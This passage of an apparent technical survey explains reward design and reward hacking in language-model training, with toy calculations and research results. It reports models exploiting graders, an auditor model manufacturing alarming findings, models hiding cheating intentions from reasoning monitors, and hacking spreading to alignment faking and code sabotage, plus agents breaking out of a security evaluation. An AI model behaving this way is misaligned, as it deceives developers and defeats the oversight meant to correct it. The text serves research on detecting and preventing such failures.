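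Van der Weij and colleagues also predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose each update doubles the weight of every approach that succeeds in the environment it comes from. A specialized habit gains only from updates in its own environment, while reasoning about the grader gains from all of them. Let that reasoning start with 1/10,000 of each habit's weight, and divide 20 updates equally among the environments:

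- With one environment, the reasoning and the habit both double 20 times, so the ratio stays at 1/10,000.
- With two, each habit doubles only 10 times, and the reasoning reaches about a tenth of its weight.
- With four, each habit doubles five times, and the reasoning ends with more than three times its weight.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, however rare it was at the start. The argument depends on which other strategies also work across all the tasks. Honestly trying to solve the problem is one, and it probably starts out far more common. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over it mainly where the grader's judgement differs from the intended objective.

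A model that consistently follows its grader may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to keep training from removing some other goal. The experiments of Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish these cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that the second requires additional reasoning about when to stop pleasing the grader. If the model never needs that reasoning during training, the reasoning might fade, leaving a model that seeks approval for its own sake. This argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown which motive, if either, develops in a real model.

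### Hacking that nobody planned

In most of the experiments above, researchers built the loophole or planted the belief, but similar behaviour occurs when developers are trying to train a useful model.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to train a model at Anthropic to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. One reward scored how concerning each investigation's findings were. Another scored the auditor as right or wrong on models with a known hidden behaviour. The auditor hacked both, learning to manufacture alarming findings under the first and to state conclusions it had not established under the second.

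Results were better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. Training also had to include harmless models. Without them, the auditor raised too many false alarms, because it could score well by flagging every model as harmful.

Højmark and colleagues collect evidence that major commercial models also attend to graders during training. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour, because a model could notice a grader without trying to please it. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that agents that had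 broken out of a security evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation was scored.

Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can hide hacking instead of ending it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied an OpenAI reasoning model that often wrote down its intention to cheat on coding tasks. When they penalized reasoning that revealed this intention, the model largely stopped stating it but kept hacking.

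The policy gradient can produce this pattern without any intention to deceive. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt 60% of the time, takes a shortcut and mentions it in its reasoning 30% of the time, and takes one without mentioning it 10% of the time. Honest attempts get an average reward of 0.5 and shortcuts get a reward of 1. The table shows how the advantages change if the trainer subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

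| Behaviour | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Open shortcut | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Silent shortcut | +0.3 | +0.6 |

The penalty lowers the average reward from 0.7 to 0.4, so the advantage of a silent shortcut doubles even though its reward hasn't changed. Honest attempts also become more likely at first, but silent shortcuts still get the highest reward. The penalty discourages open shortcuts, but it also removes the evidence developers would use to find the rest. Baker and colleagues recommend against applying strong optimization pressure directly to a model's written reasoning.

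### Does reward hacking lead to other misconduct?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research tested whether a model that learns to cheat on tests also becomes less trustworthy in general. They gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, through fictional documents or prompts, and then trained it in real coding environments, taken from Anthropic's own training, where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself.

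The environments were real, but the researchers chose ones that the model could exploit and made sure it knew how. The result shows that reward hacking can spread to other misconduct, but not how often this happens in normal training.

Preventing the hacking also prevented the wider misconduct. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better.

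One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the other misconduct largely disappeared. This suggests that much of the other misconduct arose because the model was hacking against its developers' wishes, which may have taught it to act like an untrustworthy agent. A model that has permission to exploit a test is only following instructions. However, Højmark and colleagues call the remedy partial and cite 2026 research in which common interventions hid the misconduct until a particular context triggered it.

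*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* adds evidence from a model that found its loopholes during training. At each checkpoint, the researchers asked the model general questions, unrelated to coding, that reveal misaligned attitudes. The more often the model showed all three of the abilities described earlier, the more often it gave misaligned answers, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

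Both measures rose during training, so some correlation was almost inevitable. The abilities appeared about 45 steps before the misaligned answers, which fits a causal link but doesn't prove one. The checkpoints later trained on the complete tests would make a better comparison, because they still understood the loopholes but rarely used them. If those checkpoints also gave fewer misaligned answers, the misalignment would seem to come from hacking itself rather than from understanding how to hack.

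Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Researchers at OpenAI added a small amount of data on beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare under pressure, to an otherwise realistic reinforcement learning run. The resulting model was more truthful, more open to correction, and better on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception.

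## Choosing, combining and testing a reward

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, count reward design among the most consequential choices in training a language model, because the reward determines what the model learns to do. The results so far suggest making that choice in six steps:

1. State the intended objective in words, including what the agent should avoid.
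2. Ask whether one item's value depends on the others. A quick test is whether a second copy of an item would be worth as much as the first.
3. Score items separately if their values are independent, and score the set if they aren't.
4. Choose how to share the score among the items.
5. List the cheapest ways to raise the score, and work out what each would earn.
6. During training, track the goal with a separate measure that never enters the reward.

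The right way to share credit depends on how the items are produced. If the policy samples them independently, crediting each one with its marginal contribution reduces noise without changing the goal. If they come from agents that respond to one another, assigning credit requires replays or an accurate critic. In a single long answer, step scores can speed up learning, but the trainer should reduce their weight to zero later in training or make them potential-based.

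### Three rewards for the bug reports

For the bug-finding agent, the objective might be to find as many different real faults as possible without wasting developers' time on false reports. A second report of the same fault adds nothing, so the designer should score the batch as a whole. Suppose the agent can now decide how many reports to file, so it can pad the batch or withhold reports.

The table compares one point per valid report, one point per distinct fault, and one point per distinct fault minus 0.2 for each invalid report. The last column instead subtracts 0.2 for every report that adds no new fault, whether invalid or duplicate.

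| Batch | Valid reports | Distinct faults | Minus 0.2 per invalid report | Minus 0.2 per report adding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample batch: ten reports, eight valid, three faults | 8 | 3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Duplicates: ten valid reports of the easy fault | 10 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Padding: the sample batch plus ten baseless reports | 8 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Overcaution: one valid report of the easy fault | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

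If the reward counts valid reports, an agent's best strategy is to file duplicates. Counting distinct faults removes that incentive but doesn't penalize baseless reports. If the checking script wrongly accepts even one baseless report in a hundred as a new fault, an agent can gain by filing thousands of them. With a penalty of 0.2 per invalid report, filing a baseless report increases the expected reward only if the script accepts such reports more than a sixth of the time.

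The charge for a false report, c, determines how cautious the agent becomes. A report that is valid with probability q, on a fault that no other report covers, adds q − c(1−q) on average. For a harder fault, where q = 0.5, a report adds 0.4 at c = 0.2 and nothing at c = 1. Above c = 1, the best agent reports only the easy fault. A sensible value for c is the cost of dismissing a false report divided by the value of a new fault.

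If the agent must always file ten reports, penalizing only invalid ones makes duplicates of the easy fault the safest way to fill the quota. With a penalty of c = 0.2, the best policy aims 22% of reports at the easy fault, up from 17% with no penalty, and still finds 3.47 distinct faults. At c = 1, it aims 91% at that fault and finds 1.4 distinct faults. Penalizing every report that adds no new fault, whether invalid or duplicate, avoids this. With D distinct faults in ten reports, the score is then D − c(10 − D), or (1 + c)D − 10c, which ranks policies the same way D does.

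Marginal contributions work with any of these batch scores. Under the third reward, the contributions in the sample batch are the same as before, except that each invalid report gets −0.2 instead of 0.

### Which loophole will the agent find first?

Every reward that counts distinct faults depends on the script that tells them apart. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a way to rank such a checker's weaknesses before training. They studied language models that judge maths answers. These judges often accept answers with no content, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

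A model can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define an exploit's exposure as the share of answers that contain it, times the rate at which the judge accepts it, times the number of answers per training step. With 256 answers per step, an exploit that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 30% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.7.

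They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO in 36 runs against seven judges. An exploit took hold in 12 runs. The first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Testing the judge alone would therefore have identified the wrong exploit in half of those runs. Blocking the first exploit only delayed the problem by 10 or 20 steps, after which another took hold.

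Before fine-tuning, the model used these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers had to fine-tune it to use them before they could see any exploitation within 300 steps. The method also ranks only the tricks that someone has thought to list, and a more capable model may find others.

For the bug-finding agent, the designer could have the untrained model write a few thousand reports. Suppose 1% of them trigger an already reported fault with a new error message, and the script counts them all as new. Another 10% are baseless, and the script accepts 2% of those. The script then wrongly rewards five times as many duplicates as baseless reports (1% of all reports versus 0.2%), so the designer should fix the duplicate test first.

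### Combining several measures

Designers often want several things at once, such as correct answers that are also short. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining two scores, one for a correct maths answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Because each score is either 0 or 1, their minimum and their product are the same.

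| Rule | At least one of four answers right | Average tokens | Answers both right and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum or product | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Constraint | 22.2% | 9 | 20.6% |
| Correctness gate | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

Under four of the rules, the model learned to guess an answer without any working. Guessing earns more under the equal sum, where a short guess that is right 20% of the time averages 1.2 points and a long solution that is right 80% of the time averages 0.8.

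The weighted sum gives the guess 0.28 and the long solution 0.72, yet training led to guessing. GRPO's rescaling is probably the cause. When every answer to a problem is wrong, it cancels the small weight on brevity, just as it magnified small variety bonuses. In another test that gave a bonus for negative answers, the same weights were safe for Qwen3-4B but not for a smaller model.

The minimum failed for a different reason. It gives no credit for a long correct solution, which is a natural step towards a short correct one. The model trained with the gate produced more short, correct answers than the model trained directly to produce them, so the minimum failed because its target was hard to learn directly.

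The gate multiplies the whole reward by correctness:

reward = correct × (1 + λ × short) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long right answer 0.5 and a short right answer 1. The designer must know which measure should come first. Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each measure alone and gating on the one that changes the model least, since training on an exploitable measure tends to move the model towards unusual outputs. This test picked correctness in every setting they tried, but they note that a small change doesn't prove that a measure matches the goal.

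A gate can also be too crude or too weak. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a gate ignores all differences among answers that fail it. Its method lets secondary measures change the size of an answer's advantage but not its sign, which the main measure sets. In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model received a bonus for well-aimed searches only when its answer was correct, but the bonus still led it to search on nearly every example.

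If scores vary continuously, a product and a minimum behave differently. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains models to design molecules, compares the geometric mean with a smooth version of the minimum. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, a small gain in the weakest score raises the geometric mean nine times as much as the same gain in either of the others. A smooth minimum that closely approximates the true minimum depends almost only on the weakest score. An equally weighted sum rises by the same amount whichever score improves.

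Designers can average some measures and treat others as requirements. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) averages the scores for desirable qualities but sharply reduces the whole reward if the score for an essential quality, such as factual consistency, is near zero. For the bug-finding agent, the reward could average clarity and severity but drop sharply unless the crash is valid and reproducible.

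### Limits on each measure

An older approach limits how far each measure can rise. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. They used two proxies, one for overlap with a reference reply and one for matching its intent, and took an average of other text-quality metrics as a substitute for the goal. As training raised either proxy, this average first rose and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point. Because the proxies were correlated, the best pair of values for the two together differed from their separate proxy points.

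Their method uses the proxy points as targets. The trainer keeps the model as close as possible to the original while each proxy reaches its target θᵢ, by maximizing

closeness to the original model + Σ μᵢ (average of proxy i − θᵢ).

During training, each weight μᵢ rises while its proxy is below target and falls once the proxy exceeds the target. In the best version, weights could become negative, which pushed a proxy back down. This version scored higher than standard training with fixed weights and remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% lower limited the final score, and setting them 10% higher allowed overoptimization.

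The method needs some access to the true goal to find the point where each proxy stops helping. Laidlaw and colleagues add that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a reward to choosing thresholds and weights. The brevity experiment adapted this method for its constraint, which failed along with the sums. This shows that adding a constraint isn't enough to protect the main goal, but it doesn't refute the original method, which used different proxies and looked for the point where each stopped helping.

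### Tracking the goal during training

The training reward can't show whether any of these rules has worked. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of answers that a verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. This verifier was unusually easy to exploit, since more than half the answers it accepted were already wrong at the start.

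*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a less extreme case, using combined rewards for accuracy, format, length and structure. The method with the highest training reward scored about 0.49 on held-out accuracy, while two methods with lower training rewards scored about 0.52. The researchers recorded held-out scores for only two runs of each method.

The simplest use of a held-out measure is to stop training when that measure peaks. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained on school maths problems learned to raise its score from a small judge by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. The score kept climbing after test accuracy had peaked. The paper instead penalizes large gradients during training, which gave better final accuracy than a KL penalty. Gradients also grew when the hacking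 began, which could serve as a warning, but the paper cautions that this signal can mislead for some proxies.

If the reward combines several proxies, each may stop helping at a different time, so no single stopping point suits them all. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also favors lucky measurements. Suppose 16 checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 0.015. The highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 0.027 better than it is, so its final score should come from fresh test cases.

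The held-out measure may be wrong. Gao and colleagues note that people sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Their experiments did not cover this source of error. Once a trainer adds the measure to the reward, the agent can also learn to evade it, as happened when trainers penalized models for mentioning shortcuts in their reasoning.

### A job-search agent that copied its input

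In *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took most of these steps at LinkedIn. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to read a member's profile and write a short job-search query. The query had to be portable, meaning it kept the member's transferable qualifications but left out details such as employers, dates and local place names. Stated in words, their test was whether the query would find jobs the member is qualified for.

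An 8-billion-parameter model judged each query against a rubric. The first rubric did not penalize copying from the profile, and the agent learned to copy. During this training, the average length of its queries grew from 14 characters to 106.

The researchers made two repairs. They rewrote the rubric to score five qualities, including portability and conciseness. They also added a simple program that checked each query for a date range or six-token sequence copied from the profile. If it found either, the query got the lowest reward, −1, and was not sent to the judge.

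To check the results, the researchers used a larger, independent judge from a different model family, with a sixth criterion that was not part of training. The table shows average scores from −1 to 1. Both judges graded all the models with the newer rubrics, and the researchers treat differences of up to 0.03 in the independent judge's scores as ties.

| Training | Independent judge | Training judge |
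|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.595 | 0.282 |
| GRPO, first rubric | −0.646 | −0.815 |
| GRPO, new rubric | 0.559 | 0.374 |
| GRPO, new rubric and copying rule | 0.706 | 0.548 |
| RLOO, new rubric | 0.688 | 0.525 |
| REINFORCE++, new rubric | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| PPO, new rubric | 0.612 | 0.389 |

Training with GRPO on the new rubric alone raised the training judge's score but lowered the independent judge's. Adding the copying rule raised the independent score by 0.147, more than the difference between any two algorithms trained on the new rubric alone. The training judge still overstated the improvement, measuring a gain of 0.265, about 2.4 times the independent judge's 0.111, though some of that gap comes from the extra criterion.

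Models trained with RLOO, which uses a leave-one-out baseline, and REINFORCE++, which uses the mean of the whole batch, did well without the rule and didn't copy. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO was more sensitive because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the judge gives three honest queries 0.5 and a copied one 1. With a leave-one-out baseline, the copy's advantage is 0.5. With GRPO it is 1.73, and it would be the same if the judge scored the copy only 0.01 higher than the others, so occasional small mistakes by the judge can have large effects.

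This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers did not report a run of GRPO without the division, which would have tested it directly. GRPO's queries also averaged about 17 characters with and without the rule, so long copied passages were probably rare by the end.

Lyu and colleagues found that their models exploited judges only on hard problems, where an accepted trick had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy ones. Most of that difference comes from subtracting the group mean. The judges accepted about 21% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, so a reward of 1 exceeds the mean by 0.79 on hard problems and 0.36 on easy ones. The ratio is therefore already 2.2 before dividing by the group's standard deviation.

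### Choosing which outputs to label

Expert labels can correct a judge's mistakes, but only those that the labelled examples reveal. Designers usually label outputs from the untrained model, which may rarely reveal the mistakes that training will exploit. The standard alternative is to collect new labels after each round of training. Wang and colleagues report that this slows overoptimization but helps less with each round.

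Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose choosing the examples by what a trained model might produce. They call the method envelope sampling. It starts from a bound on how much true reward, net of the KL penalty, the trainer loses by using the corrected judge:

loss ≤ (1/2β) × C × V.

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, and V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the distribution that supplied the labelled examples. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all outputs and plausible trained models, of the probability that the model gives an output to the probability that the output is chosen for labelling. C is huge if training could make an output common but the labelling almost never includes it.

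C is smallest when the designer samples each output in proportion to the highest probability that any plausible trained model gives it. Any other distribution that lowers some of the ratios raises others. The designer can approximate this distribution by training a model on the flawed judge, sampling from that model, and keeping rare outputs more often than common ones.

The researchers tested this on 58 trivia questions where a user first states a wrong answer. The model agreed with the user 3.1% of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement, and optimizing for the judge's reward raised the error rate to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the untrained model's answers, the error rate stayed above 33%, but with 256 labels from envelope sampling, it fell to 2.1%. Envelope sampling chose wrong answers half the time, so it needed about 450 draws to cover every right and wrong answer, compared with more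 than 14,000 from the untrained model. The researchers calculated the optimized policies exactly, so this test avoids the complications of real training.

In a more realistic test, a model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. Its judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. The researchers gave another model eight labelled notes and had it rewrite the judge's rubric.

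| Notes used to repair the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| From the untrained model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| From envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The repair prevented serious harm, but quality barely rose above its starting level. A stronger language model supplied the reference scores, so physicians might judge the notes differently. The theory also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which designers usually can't verify.

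### Ensembles and regularization

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies this using Gao and colleagues' setup, in which a larger reward model stands in for people. Ensembles can remove errors that differ between models, but not errors that the models share. Li and colleagues cite evidence that, for this reason, ensembles reduce hacking but don't eliminate it.

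Averaging reward models helps less when they share errors. In the earlier best-of-16 example, choosing by a single reward model gave an output worth 1.25 on average, compared with 1.77 for a perfect judge. Averaging four models with independent errors would raise this to 1.58. If the models share half of their error variance, averaging four would give only 1.39, and adding more models could not raise it above about 1.45.

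Regularization limits how far the agent can move towards outputs where the proxy is untested. Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty was the most successful in the experiments described earlier, and it was less sensitive than a KL penalty to how strongly it was applied. They estimate it by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Their theory allows a weaker penalty when the proxy correlates more closely with the goal.

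### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these remedies leave the agent maximizing whatever reward the designer finally writes. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead have the agent treat that reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. In symbols,

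P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(b × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training),

where b measures how skilled the designer is. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards to a range of possible true rewards.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that must reach a target while avoiding grass. The designer tests it on a map of grass and dirt and forgets about lava. An agent that follows the written reward literally may cross lava in a new environment. Any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test map, so the inverse reward design agent remains uncertain about how bad lava is. It plans for the worst of the rewards it treats as possible, and so takes a detour around the lava.

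In simulations, this agent entered lava less often than the literal agent, even when it had no lava detector and saw only raw sensor readings. The task was harder for both agents when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

The same reasoning could help with the flawed script in the bug-report example. Suppose that in every program used for testing, each fault produced exactly one error message. The designer might then have meant to reward either distinct messages or distinct faults. If the agent can estimate both counts, a batch that triggers one fault with five messages scores 5 for messages and 1 for faults, while a batch with three faults scores 3 on both. An agent that plans for the worst case would choose the second batch.

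This caution also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar things that might be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer instead. Their method also has to solve a planning problem for many possible rewards, which limited it to small grids and rewards that are weighted sums of features. It assumes that designers' mistakes are random, not systematic. The true reward, or something close to it, must also be among the possibilities the agent considers. Planning for the worst case can't make the agent count faults by their underlying cause if it never considers that possibility.
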